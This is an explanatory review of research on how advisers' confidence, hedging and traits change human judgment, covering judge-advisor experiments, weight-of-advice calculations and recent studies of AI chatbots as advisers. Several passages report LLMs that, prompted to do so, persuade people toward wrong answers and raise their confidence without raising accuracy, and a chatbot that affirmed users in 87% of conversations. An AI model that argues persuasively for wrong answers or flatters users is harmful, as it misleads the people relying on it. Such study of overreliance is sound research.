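# How an AI adviser's traits affect the quality of human judgment

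## How researchers measure what advice does to a judgment

People often seek advice before making a judgment. A patient facing surgery asks a second doctor, a manager shows a forecast to an analyst, and more and more people ask AI chatbots such questions. Since the 1990s, psychologists have run experiments on how people use advice, and researchers who study AI have borrowed their methods.

An AI adviser may sound certain or hedge, admit that it does not know, flatter the person who asks or contradict them. Any of these traits can change how far people follow the advice, how sure they feel afterwards and how much they like the adviser. These effects are separate from whether people end up closer to the truth, which takes a particular kind of experiment to measure.

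### The judge-advisor experiment

In the usual set-up, one person, the judge, estimates a quantity they don't know, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an estimate from an adviser, who worked on the question independently and has no part in the decision. The judge then gives a final estimate, which may repeat the first. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, trace this framework to a 1995 paper by the psychologists Sniezek and Buckley. Because the researcher has both of the judge's estimates and knows the true value, they can measure how far the judge's estimate moved after the advice and whether it became more accurate.

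To measure the movement, most studies compute the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the judge travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it outright. Suppose a judge is estimating a distance that is actually 500 km. The judge first says 400 km, the adviser says 560, and the judge settles on 448. The judge has moved 48 of the 160 km between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.30. The advice reduced the judge's error from 100 km to 52 km. Averaging the two estimates would have given 480 km, an error of only 20 km, while adopting the advice outright would have left an error of 60 km.

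The weight is undefined when the advice equals the judge's initial estimate, because the formula's denominator is then zero. Such advice can still make the judge more confident, so many researchers also ask judges to rate their confidence before and after the advice.

### Why averaging helps, and when it does not

The midpoint did well in the example because the judge guessed too low and the adviser too high, so their errors partly cancelled. When both err in the same direction, nothing cancels, and the midpoint's error is the mean of their errors. Averaging therefore does at least as well as picking one of the two estimates at random would in the long run.

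Bednarik and Schultze calculate the benefit of averaging the judge's and adviser's estimates in terms of error variance, the average of a person's squared errors. They assume that the judge and adviser err independently and that neither systematically estimates too high or too low. If *m* is the adviser's error variance divided by the judge's, averaging leaves the judge with (1 + *m*)/4 of the original error variance. When the two are equally accurate, *m* is 1 and averaging halves the variance. Averaging is better than ignoring the advice as long as *m* is below 3, so even a noticeably less accurate adviser can help.

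Equal weighting is best only when the judge and the adviser are equally accurate. Under the same assumptions, the best weight of advice is 1/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the adviser's error variance divided by the judge's. This weight is 50% when the two are equally accurate and 75% when the adviser's error variance is a third of the judge's.

Giving advice too little weight does more harm when the adviser is much more accurate than the judge, as AI now is on many tasks. A judge who gives an equally accurate adviser a weight of 0.30 is left with 58% of the original error variance, compared with 50% at the ideal weight. If the adviser's error variance is a third of the judge's, the same weight leaves 52%, compared with 25% at the ideal weight.

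Judges seldom know *m*. Most have no record of the adviser's past errors and have to guess from what they can observe, including how sure the adviser sounds. Bednarik and Schultze consider a judge who overrates her own ability threefold relative to the adviser's. If the two are equally able, she will give the advice a weight of 25% and keep about 63% of her error variance, so she would have done better to average the two estimates. In their analysis, rough weighting is more accurate than plain averaging when the difference in ability is sizeable and the judge has some idea of it, while averaging is more accurate when the difference is small or hard to see. These calculations assume that the judge's and adviser's errors are independent, since averaging does not remove an error they share.

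Two judges can also give advice the same average weight and gain very different amounts of accuracy from it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who keeps the first estimate on 70% of questions and adopts the advice on the other 30%. The average weight is 0.30, although this person never combines two estimates. If the adviser is equally accurate and the judge has no skill at choosing when to switch, this approach gains nothing, while moving 30% of the way every time removes 42% of the error variance. Real judges do some of each. Soll and Larrick, whose work Love and colleagues build on, plotted the weights from individual answers and found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. In Love and colleagues' own experiment, 89 people estimated the proportion of blue and orange pixels in a display with the help of a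 machine's recommendation, and a simple averaging rule described their behaviour best.

### Egocentric discounting

Judges generally give their own estimate more weight than the adviser's when equal weight would be more accurate, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effects from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, and found that judges moved on average 39% of the way towards the advice. They moved 32% of the way when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. The judges' age, gender and culture made no detectable difference. With a neutrally described adviser, judges moved further on forecasts and matters of opinion (55%) than on questions with a definite answer (35%).

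The difference between 32% and 37% is uncertain. Bailey and colleagues found a difference in one of their models (p = 0.037), but they treat the two figures as alike in their discussion. The overall 39% may also be somewhat too high. Their tests for publication bias suggested that some studies with low weights are missing from the literature, and researchers usually record a zero when a judge moves away from the advice, which can only raise the average.

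Bailey and colleagues conclude that people weight advice by its perceived quality, not its actual accuracy. Their data support the claim about perceived quality better than the claim about accuracy, because they could code the advice's actual accuracy for only 35% of the effects and left it out of their combined model. If a line of description can shift the weight of advice from about a third to about a half, an adviser's manner might plausibly do the same, even when the quality of the advice stays the same.

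Researchers have not settled why people discount advice. One proposal is anchoring, in which judges start from their first estimate and adjust too little. Another is that judges know the reasons behind their own estimate but cannot see the adviser's. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, collect evidence that neither explanation is enough, though either mechanism could still contribute in ordinary cases. Discounting persists when judges get the advice before they see the question, and so have no first estimate to anchor on. It also persists in unfamiliar situations, where judges have few private reasons to draw on. Wang and Du attribute discounting to a combination of confidence in oneself and lack of trust in the adviser. Their participants estimated the number of coins in photographs of a glass. Blurring the photographs lowered people's confidence in their estimates,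 and the weight of advice was 0.45, compared with 0.36 for clear photographs. In another experiment, the weight was 0.51 when they introduced the adviser as a trained expert and 0.20 when they introduced the adviser as a novice. The expert's advice was also more accurate, so the difference may not be due to the introduction alone.

Fear of being misled may also contribute. Bailey and colleagues suggest that judges give more weight to the risk of bad advice than to the prospect of good advice, which would explain why judges treat an adviser they know nothing about much like a poor one.

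The weight of advice measures only the effect on the question at hand, but advice can also improve a judge's later estimates. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, ran three experiments on whether advice about one problem improves the judge's *first* estimate on the next. In the first experiment, 189 students estimated air distances between European capitals, ten times without advice and then twenty times more. In the second phase, some heard the same adviser throughout, some heard a new one each time, and a control group answered every question twice without advice, so that the researchers could tell learning from practice. Across the three experiments, first estimates improved, particularly after good advice, and judges did not need to be told how accurate the adviser was. A judge who keeps finding the advice higher than her own estimates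 can start guessing higher. Scoring only the final answers misses this benefit, and would also miss the harm if a judge picked up a bad adviser's bias, which Schultze and colleagues think is possible.

### Questions with two possible answers

Some questions have only two possible answers, such as whether a skin lesion is malignant or benign, or whether a headline is true or false. The judge can't move partway toward the advice on these questions, so researchers look at the cases in which the judge's first answer and the AI's advice differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts these cases into four outcomes. A judge who was right can keep that answer or switch to the wrong one, and a judge who was wrong can accept the correct advice or reject it. When the judge and the AI agree from the start, researchers can't tell from the final answer whether the AI had any influence.

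When judge and AI disagree about a question with two options, exactly one of them is right. Let *p* be the share of these disagreements in which the AI is right, *h* the share of its right advice that the judge follows, and *f* the share of its wrong advice that the judge follows. The judge ends up right either by following right advice or by refusing wrong advice, so

accuracy = *p*·*h* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

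Acceptance is how often the judge follows advice, right or wrong. Discrimination is how much more often the judge follows right advice than wrong advice (*h* − *f*). Many studies of AI use the term "appropriate reliance", which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as the ability to tell correct from incorrect AI advice and to act on the difference.

Suppose an AI is right in 60% of disagreements (*p*), and people follow its right advice 70% of the time (*h*) and its wrong advice 50% of the time (*f*). Their accuracy in those disagreements is 0.42 + 0.20, or 62%. If a more persuasive manner leads them to follow 90% of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong, their accuracy falls to 0.54 + 0.04, or 58%. In general, a trait that raises both *h* and *f* improves decisions only if *p* times the rise in *h* is larger than (1 − *p*) times the rise in *f*.

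Accepting more advice is not always harmful. People who cannot tell right advice from wrong still become more accurate by following more of it, as long as the AI is right more often than they are when the two disagree. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (Schoeffer et al.) makes the same point about "blind" adherence, which can improve results without improving judgment.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in ten datasets with more than 41,000 real human decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases, and the AI was right in roughly 62% of those. People adopted its right advice only 34% of the time but rejected its wrong advice 80% of the time. Under the formula, these rates give an accuracy of about 52% on the disagreements, while always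 deferring to the AI would have given 62%. A trait that only made the AI more persuasive would probably have helped these people, although it did harm in the invented example, where people were already following most of the right advice.

An increase in following correct advice can be offset by a decrease in rejecting incorrect advice. In preliminary results from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people who saw a predicted outcome beside the AI's recommendation followed 84% of correct recommendations and overrode 29% of incorrect ones, compared with 82% and 35% across all conditions. Accuracy did not change. A researcher who measured only acceptance would have concluded that the display helped. Measuring only acceptance is common, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the practice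 to judge-advisor research on human advice, where reliance typically meant acceptance.

### AI advice beside human advice

Early studies of whether people trust computer advice had contradictory results. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion. According to Love and colleagues, they found that people lost more trust in an algorithm they saw make a mistake than in a human they saw make the same mistake. In 2019 Logg and colleagues reported algorithm appreciation, which *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines as a greater willingness to follow identical advice when it comes from an algorithm. Part of the contradiction came from differences between the tasks. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Castelo and colleagues that aversion is stronger for subjective tasks that seem to need human insight.

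Those studies predate chatbots that can argue a case, and in experiments from 2026 the argument seems to matter more than the label. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) varied the label. Its 69 participants forecast municipal figures and saw preset numbers attributed to a workplace AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The average weights of advice were 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, respectively. Pooling the same answers differently gave 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, with wide and overlapping margins of error, so participants showed no clear preference for AI or human advice.

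In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them live with an adviser for up to five minutes. In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either another participant or GPT-5, a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. The researchers assigned each adviser a right or wrong answer to defend. People ended up agreeing with the LLM 83% of the time and with human advisers 65%. The researchers didn't tell people which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to the LLM recognised it as an AI. The LLM's messages were about four times as long as the human ones, so its advantage may come more from fluency and the amount of argument than from any preference for machines.

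People accepted the LLM's advice more often, but their discrimination between right and wrong advice may not have been better. On the last question, the adviser always contradicted the judge and was right half the time. The LLM persuaded people in 78% of cases when it defended the right answer and 63% when it defended the wrong one, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisers. By the formula, people were right about 58% of the time after talking to the LLM and 66% after talking to a person. The difference in discrimination between the two kinds of adviser was not statistically significant, so these numbers illustrate the danger more than they establish it. The design also made the LLM wrong far more often than it would be if it chose its own answers. At the same rates of persuasion, the LLM would be the better adviser if it were right in more than about 70% of disagreements.

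Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn which LLMs to trust. In one experiment, participants saw the right answer after each decision. An LLM that had argued for four right answers in a row then persuaded 95% of them on a fifth question, compared with 61% for an LLM that had argued for four wrong ones. Without this feedback, the LLM's record made almost no difference, with figures of 90% and 89%. The fifth question was one on which the participant had been especially unsure, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

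Researchers often ask people what they think of an adviser, but the answers may not show whether the advice changes what people do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Those who had an adviser rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, by about nine-tenths of a standard deviation, a large difference. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these did not differ significantly. Because a donation has no correct size, the experiment does not measure whether advice makes judgments more accurate.

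### Where an AI's traits come from

An AI's manner depends partly on choices made by the people who build and deploy it. Developers train a language model on a large amount of text and then on people's ratings of its answers, which rewards whatever the raters like, whether accuracy or a pleasant tone. They also write rules for how the model should behave. OpenAI, in its published Model Spec, and Anthropic, in its published constitution for Claude, both ask for honesty about uncertainty and warn against flattery. Whoever deploys the model can then add instructions that the user never sees. Jones and colleagues used such instructions to get persuasive wrong advice from a model that could have answered correctly if asked to. But instructions don't fully determine how a model behaves. Maier and colleagues gave their chatbot little more than a neutral description of the donation task, and it still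 affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The user also shapes the advice. When the researchers put the donation question to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the conversations where it named a sum, the average was about £37, almost exactly what the human advisers suggested.

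## Confident advisers who are right and confident advisers who are wrong

Psychologists have two accounts of how people respond to an adviser's confidence when they don't know the adviser's record. According to the confidence heuristic, people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy and follow whoever sounds surest. According to the calibration hypothesis, people look at whether an adviser's confidence matches the adviser's accuracy, so someone who was confident and wrong loses more credibility than someone who was hesitant and wrong. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested both accounts in two experiments and found that people's response depends largely on whether they can check the advice.

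### Why people follow the surest adviser

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers, who each gave the probability that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought this adviser knew more, and in the third experiment they credited the adviser with more correct predictions.

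According to Sah and colleagues, the two advisers always predicted the same direction, so they were right equally often, on 18 of 24 trials. The overconfident one added 15 percentage points, giving 80% where the other gave 65%. Price and Stone partly acknowledge another possible explanation. On each of the 18 correct trials, the overconfident adviser's number was closer to what happened, so a student checking one stock at a time would have seen that adviser do better on most trials. The students also made no forecasts of their own and apparently earned nothing for choosing the better adviser, so they had little reason to track accuracy carefully.

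Following confidence can also be sensible. Thomas and McFadyen, who proposed the confidence heuristic in 1995, used game theory to show that it leads people to good joint decisions if speakers sound sure in proportion to what they know and if speaker and listener want the same outcome. A used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last five more years wants something different from the customer, so the customer has good reason to ignore the dealer's confidence.

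*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) tested the heuristic on pairs of people with a shared interest. In the first experiment, 28 pairs of students tried to identify a suspect among nine photographs. One student in each pair had a composite picture that closely resembled the suspect, and the other had a poor likeness. They could talk for up to two minutes but could not see each other's picture. Each earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed. Students reported more confidence when they had the good likeness (70% against 57%, measured after the discussion). Pairs agreed on the right face in 61% of trials and on a wrong one in 32%.

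Pulford and colleagues had also run a pilot study in which other people did the task alone. Those with the poor likeness found the right face 7% of the time, and those with the good likeness 73%. After discussion, students with the poor likeness were right 60% of the time and those with the good likeness 66%. Discussion therefore made the better-informed student slightly less accurate and the other much more accurate, raising average accuracy from about 40% to 63%.

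In two more experiments, pairs judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target, a task that gives people little to argue about. They agreed on the better-informed member's shape in 86% and 85% of trials. Some of that agreement was chance, since people with weak evidence had picked the right shape 53% of the time alone. Instant messages worked as well as talking face to face, so people can evidently pick up the signal from plain text. Timing was part of the signal. The better-informed member suggested an answer first in 73% of trials, and people who tended to go first also tended to persuade their partners, even when their evidence was weak. Pulford and colleagues varied the evidence, not the confidence, so their results can't separate the effect of sounding sure from that of answering quickly or having better reasons.

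### Why errors hurt confident advisers more

The calibration hypothesis comes from experiments on courtroom witnesses. In the first, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted uncertainty, and in half the versions the witness wrongly placed the thief's departure an hour and a half too early. Students found the confident witness more credible when there was no error, but the uncertain witness more credible when there was one. In the second experiment, 103 people compared a confident and an uncertain witness who disagreed about a car accident. They believed the confident one until they learned that both witnesses had been mistaken about their own activities earlier that day, and then they favoured the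 uncertain one. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* that people infer how well a witness's confidence tracks the truth.

*The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008) proposes that people presume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they learn how the person's confidence and accuracy actually relate. On this view, confident advisers should have the advantage as long as nobody can check their accuracy. The confidence heuristic predicts the same advantage, and the two accounts differ only about what happens after people discover the advisers' errors.

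*You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment that suggests judging calibration takes effort. Two witnesses were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, while the other was confident only when right. Both then testified again, confidently. Adults believed the better-calibrated witness, but five- and six-year-olds believed the one who had always been confident, as did adults distracted by a demanding second task.

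### Guessing weights from photographs

In their first study, Sah and colleagues asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs. The weights ran from 90 to 230 pounds, a range the researchers divided into fourteen ten-pound bands. Participants spread 100% probability over the bands, or put it all on one if they were certain. They then saw the one band an adviser had chosen and the adviser's confidence, in the form "Your advisor is 65% confident", and could revise their estimate. The researchers told them that the adviser had seen a full-body picture and so had better information.

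Each participant had one of four fictional advisers, who was either confident or unsure and either accurate or inaccurate. Confident advisers gave confidence ratings of 85% to 100% (mean 95%), and unsure advisers gave ratings of 25% to 35% (mean 30%). For the first five photographs, accurate advisers always chose the correct weight band, while inaccurate advisers were always two to four bands too high or too low. After each of these photographs, participants learned the person's true weight.

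The last five photographs formed a test phase, which measured how much influence the adviser had kept. Every adviser now gave the right band, with no confidence rating, and participants no longer learned the true weight. Afterwards, participants rated whether their adviser was competent, consistent and reliable, and whether they had trusted, liked and followed the adviser. Sah and colleagues averaged the six ratings into a credibility score. They measured persuasion by the weight of advice, using the average of each participant's probabilities as the estimate.

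Participants earned lottery tickets for accuracy, with one $100 prize for every twenty people. According to a footnote, they earned 2*p* tickets, where *p* was the probability they had put on the right band, minus the sum of the squared probabilities on the wrong bands. Someone who put 80% on one band and 20% on another would gain 1.56 tickets if the first was right and lose 0.24 if the second was. Scoring rules of this kind normally reward people for reporting their probabilities honestly, but the formula as printed does not. A person who was truly 80% sure would expect 1.40 tickets from claiming certainty and only 1.20 from reporting 80%. The footnote may contain an error, and few participants are likely to have worked this out.

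The credibility scores fit the calibration hypothesis, at least for advisers who were wrong:

| | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the first five photographs | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Wrong on the first five photographs | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence raised the credibility of accurate advisers and lowered that of inaccurate ones, and both differences were statistically significant. But accuracy mattered far more than calibration. If a judge takes each adviser's average confidence at face value and treats the five photographs as independent, an adviser who is 95% sure would be wrong all five times in about one in three million cases, so the confident, inaccurate adviser was clearly miscalibrated. An adviser who is 30% sure would be right all five times in about one in 400 cases and wrong all five times in about one in six. The unsure adviser who was always wrong was therefore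 better calibrated than the unsure adviser who was always right, yet people trusted the accurate one far more.

Confidence had no detectable effect on persuasion. In the test phase, the average weight of advice was 0.67 for people with confident advisers and 0.71 for people with unsure ones, a difference well within chance. It was 0.84 for people whose adviser had been accurate and 0.54 for people whose adviser had been inaccurate. The first five photographs gave the same pattern. Even an adviser who had missed all five times moved people about halfway towards the advice, further than the 39% average that Bailey and colleagues found across studies. This is probably partly because the adviser had supposedly seen a full-body picture. The formula may also have contributed, because it used absolute distances and so counted moves away from the advice as moves towards it.

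Later work suggests that the penalty for overconfidence depends on how people express it. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, had participants compare a confident person with a cautious one, then revealed how each had performed. Participants initially preferred the confident person, whether that person showed confidence through words or manner. After learning that the confident person had performed poorly, they rated that person below the cautious one if the confidence had been verbal. If it had been in posture or tone of voice, they still preferred the confident person, unless the display clearly referred to a claim that turned out to be false. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues argue that confidence shown through manner is easier to deny afterwards. Sah and colleagues' advisers stated a percentage beside each estimate on the first five photographs,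 which made their confidence very hard to deny. People may more easily excuse a chatbot that writes confidently without giving a figure, although neither team tested that.

### When the adviser's record is missing or costs money

For their second study, Sah and colleagues recruited 377 people and kept only the first five photographs. They used the same four kinds of adviser but varied the feedback participants got on the adviser's accuracy. One group learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right and, if not, by how many bands the adviser had missed. A second group got no feedback. A third group could buy the feedback before each photograph for one lottery ticket.

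With free feedback, the results mostly repeated those of the first study. The confident adviser who was always wrong again had the lowest credibility, at 2.39, compared with 2.98 for the unsure adviser who was always wrong. This time people did not mark down accurate advisers for being unsure (4.27, against 4.41 for confident ones). The weights of advice show how the balance changed when feedback was harder to get:

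| Feedback on the adviser | Confident vs unsure adviser | Accurate vs inaccurate adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 vs 0.63 (not significant) | 0.82 vs 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 vs 0.60 | 0.77 vs 0.79 (not significant) |
| For sale | 0.77 vs 0.54 | no significant difference |

Without feedback, people moved almost all the way to a confident adviser's estimate, whether or not it was right. They also rated accurate and inaccurate advisers as equally accurate, so they had not noticed the errors.

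People were more cautious in rating their advisers than in following their advice. Without feedback, when people could not check the advice, they rated the credibility of confident, accurate advisers at 3.54, compared with 4.41 with feedback. Yet the weight of advice for these advisers did not differ significantly (0.89 without feedback and 0.84 with it). In general, credibility ratings were a poor guide to influence. The correlation between the two was 0.44 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, where credibility would account for only about 4% of the variation in how far people moved toward the advice.

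Moving this far is reasonable if the adviser's stated confidence is honest. Assuming normally distributed errors centred on the band, someone who is 95% sure of a ten-pound band has a typical error of about 2.5 pounds, and someone who is 30% sure has a typical error of about 13. For a judge whose own typical error is 20 pounds, an invented but plausible figure, Bednarik and Schultze's formula gives ideal weights of 0.98 and 0.70. The observed weights of 0.93 and 0.60 are a little lower, so participants responded roughly as they should have if stated confidence had predicted accuracy. It did not in this experiment, because Sah and colleagues had assigned confidence and accuracy independently.

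Of the participants who could buy feedback, 44% did so at least once, and they accepted about 22% of all offers. They bought feedback less often when the adviser was confident, an average of 0.63 times out of five, compared with 1.58 times when the adviser was unsure. With a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% with an unsure one. The adviser's accuracy had no effect on buying feedback.

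Declining to buy feedback was often reasonable. The price was high given that participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph, and the feedback arrived only after their final estimate, so it could help only with later photographs. But judges most need to check a confident adviser who is wrong, because they move so far towards the advice, and the adviser's confidence made them less likely to check. Among participants who never bought feedback, the weight of advice was 0.83 for confident advisers and 0.42 for unsure ones. Among those who bought it, confidence made almost no difference (0.67 and 0.68), while accuracy made a large one (0.91 for accurate advisers and 0.50 for inaccurate ones). Participants chose whether to buy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they approached the task.

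These results may also explain why Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident adviser even though they could see how the stocks had done. Sah and colleagues suggest that keeping track of the advisers was not worth the effort because the students had nothing at stake. They add that the gap of 15 percentage points may have been too small for the students to notice any overconfidence. In their own studies, the gap was 65 points.

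Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who scored low on a test of reflective thinking took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while people who scored high tended to take it as a sign of incompetence. The difference disappeared when the situation seemed highly predictable. Advisers who made several forecasts also seemed more expert when their confidence varied between forecasts, and could gain by lowering their average confidence if they varied it more. If an adviser is equally sure of everything, their confidence doesn't help judges tell good advice from bad, so it makes sense to favour an adviser whose confidence varies, provided that it is higher when the advice is more accurate.

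### From influence to accuracy

Sah and colleagues do not report how accurate participants' final estimates were, and neither credibility nor the weight of advice shows whether people got closer to the truth. But in the test phase of the first study the advice was always right, so any movement towards it was an improvement. People whose adviser had been accurate before moved 84% of the way to the right band, and people whose adviser had been inaccurate moved 54%. The second group had learned to distrust the adviser after five errors. That distrust would have protected them from a sixth error, but it made them less accurate once the adviser improved.

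In the second study, the effect of confidence on accuracy would depend on how often the adviser is right. Suppose a judge guesses 30 pounds too low. If the advice is exactly right, a weight of 0.93 leaves an error of about 2 pounds and a weight of 0.60 leaves an error of 12. If the advice is 30 pounds too high, the same weights leave errors of about 26 and 6 pounds. The adviser's confidence therefore reduces the error by about 10 pounds when the advice is right and increases it by about 20 when the advice is wrong, so it helps on average only if the adviser is right more than two-thirds of the time. This threshold changes with the size and direction of the errors. Sah and colleagues' advisers were right every time or never, while most real advisers, including AI systems, are right some of the time.

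People can also become much surer without becoming more accurate. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked participants how confident they were before and after each conversation with an LLM. They did not vary how confident the LLM sounded. On the last question, average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The LLM always contradicted the participant on this question and was right about half the time, so participants could have become more accurate only by telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Participants whose LLM had been wrong on every earlier question rated it as often incorrect, yet most of them still followed it on this one.

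Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, measured final accuracy directly and varied confidence and accuracy separately. Their 89 participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, estimated its direction and stated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's estimate and confidence and gave a final answer. Each participant worked with seven advisers, built from the participant's own results, for 54 trials each. Two advisers differed from the participant in accuracy, one by 20 percentage points more and the other by 20 points less. Two were as accurate as the participant, but one was 20 points more confident and the other 20 points less. Another two matched the participant's average accuracy and confidence, but only one was more confident when it was more accurate. The seventh matched the participant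 in every respect.

Zonca and colleagues compared participants' final answers with those of a statistical model that made the best possible use of the information participants had on each trial. Participants adapted to the different advisers, and the advice generally made them more accurate, but they fell well short of the model, especially with the better advisers. They reacted too strongly to an adviser's average confidence, which was unrelated to accuracy in this design. They also gave their own confidence too much weight, and so made too little use of the difference between it and the adviser's confidence on a particular trial. Participants made the same errors in the second experiment, even though the researchers told them how accurate and how confident both they and the adviser were, and how closely each one's confidence followed accuracy.

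## Different ways for an adviser to say it is unsure

An adviser can express doubt about their own knowledge or about the outcome. Someone who says "I am not sure, but I think that the Chicago Cubs will win" is an unsure adviser. Someone who says there is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win gives uncertain advice, but may be completely sure of that figure. Research on the confidence heuristic had not established whether people dislike unsure advisers or uncertain advice.

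### How people rate the two

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, distinguished advisers who say they are unsure from advice that is itself uncertain, in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In the first six studies, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. Each piece of advice came from a different adviser, and all of it was good because the researchers took it from well-calibrated betting markets. Only some advisers began with "I am not sure, but". Separately, the researchers varied whether the advice was a flat prediction ("The Chicago Cubs will win this game"), a range of scores, a probability, or a statement that one team was "more likely" to win. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), participants then rated how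 persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed.

Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were not sure, but not to advisers who gave ranges or said an outcome was "more likely". They rated advisers who gave a 57% chance, whether exact or approximate, above those who made a flat prediction. The exception was that they gave lower ratings to an otherwise confident adviser who said a team "will probably win" than to one who said it would win.

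The way people talk about doubt may explain the pattern. *Dealing with Uncertain Situations*, a review of psychological research, reports that people say how "sure" or "confident" they are when they lack knowledge, and how "likely" something is when the event is still undecided. If listeners hear the words the same way, "I am not sure" suggests that a better adviser might know more, while a 57% chance may be the most anyone can know about a baseball game. Two of the wordings don't fit this explanation. "Probably" describes the event, yet people disliked it. "I am X% confident that" describes the adviser, yet people rated it the same as a flat prediction. People may also reward precision, but that would not explain why "more likely" did better than "probably".

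In the last two studies, participants chose between two advisers. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice, but they do dislike advisors who are uncertain* (2022), a blog post by an economist who makes population projections for local councils, quotes the figures. When one adviser gave a flat prediction and the other gave an approximate chance, 82% chose the second adviser if that adviser gave the chance, and 16% if that adviser gave the flat prediction, so more than four in five preferred the uncertain advice in either position. The economist suggests that predictions made with complete certainty may lack credibility.

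This seems to conflict with Price and Stone's finding that students preferred a financial adviser who said 80% to one who said 65%, but both of those advisers gave probabilities. Gaertig and Simmons also found that people preferred uncertain advice to flat predictions more strongly when the stated probability was higher. People may prefer a high probability to a low one and still distrust an adviser who claims to know the result.

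The 2018 studies mainly measured what participants liked. Participants were no less likely to follow uncertain advice than flat predictions, and they had no reason to be, since they should pick the same team whether the adviser gives it a 57% chance of winning or says it will certainly win. Because the advice was always good, the studies could not test whether uncertain wording helps people reject bad advice.

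### Forecasts with a margin of error

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, directly measured whether people accept advice. In 12 studies, 17,615 people made their own predictions, mostly of sports scores, and then saw the forecast of a statistical model or a human adviser. One group saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game, while the other also saw a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own forecast or the adviser's, with a bonus for accuracy. Two studies instead measured the weight of advice, which is how far people move their own forecast toward the adviser's.

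In all but one study, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant. The result held for wider and narrower intervals, and with and without information about the adviser's past performance. It also held for both better and worse advice, so there is no sign that an interval helped people tell better advice from worse. The effect on their accuracy would depend on whether the adviser's forecasts were better than their own.

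Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons for the effect. An adviser who admits that the future is uncertain may be more believable, and people can use the interval to check their own guess. Someone who predicted 75 points and sees a range of 30 to 60 has a reason to reconsider.

A judge can also use a well-calibrated interval to work out how much weight to give the advice, which isn't possible with a statement like "I am not sure." In the basketball studies, the intervals ran 12 points either side of the best guess at 75% confidence, or 17 points at 90%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, both intervals imply a typical error of about 10 points. A fan whose own guesses typically miss by 15 points could put the two typical errors into Bednarik and Schultze's formula and give the model a weight of about two-thirds.

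### How people read a chatbot's hedges

Nobody knows the score of a game before it is played, but many questions that people ask a chatbot already have an answer. Any doubt about those answers comes from the limits of the chatbot's knowledge, even if the chatbot words it impersonally. This makes it harder to tell whether the adviser is unsure or the advice itself is uncertain.

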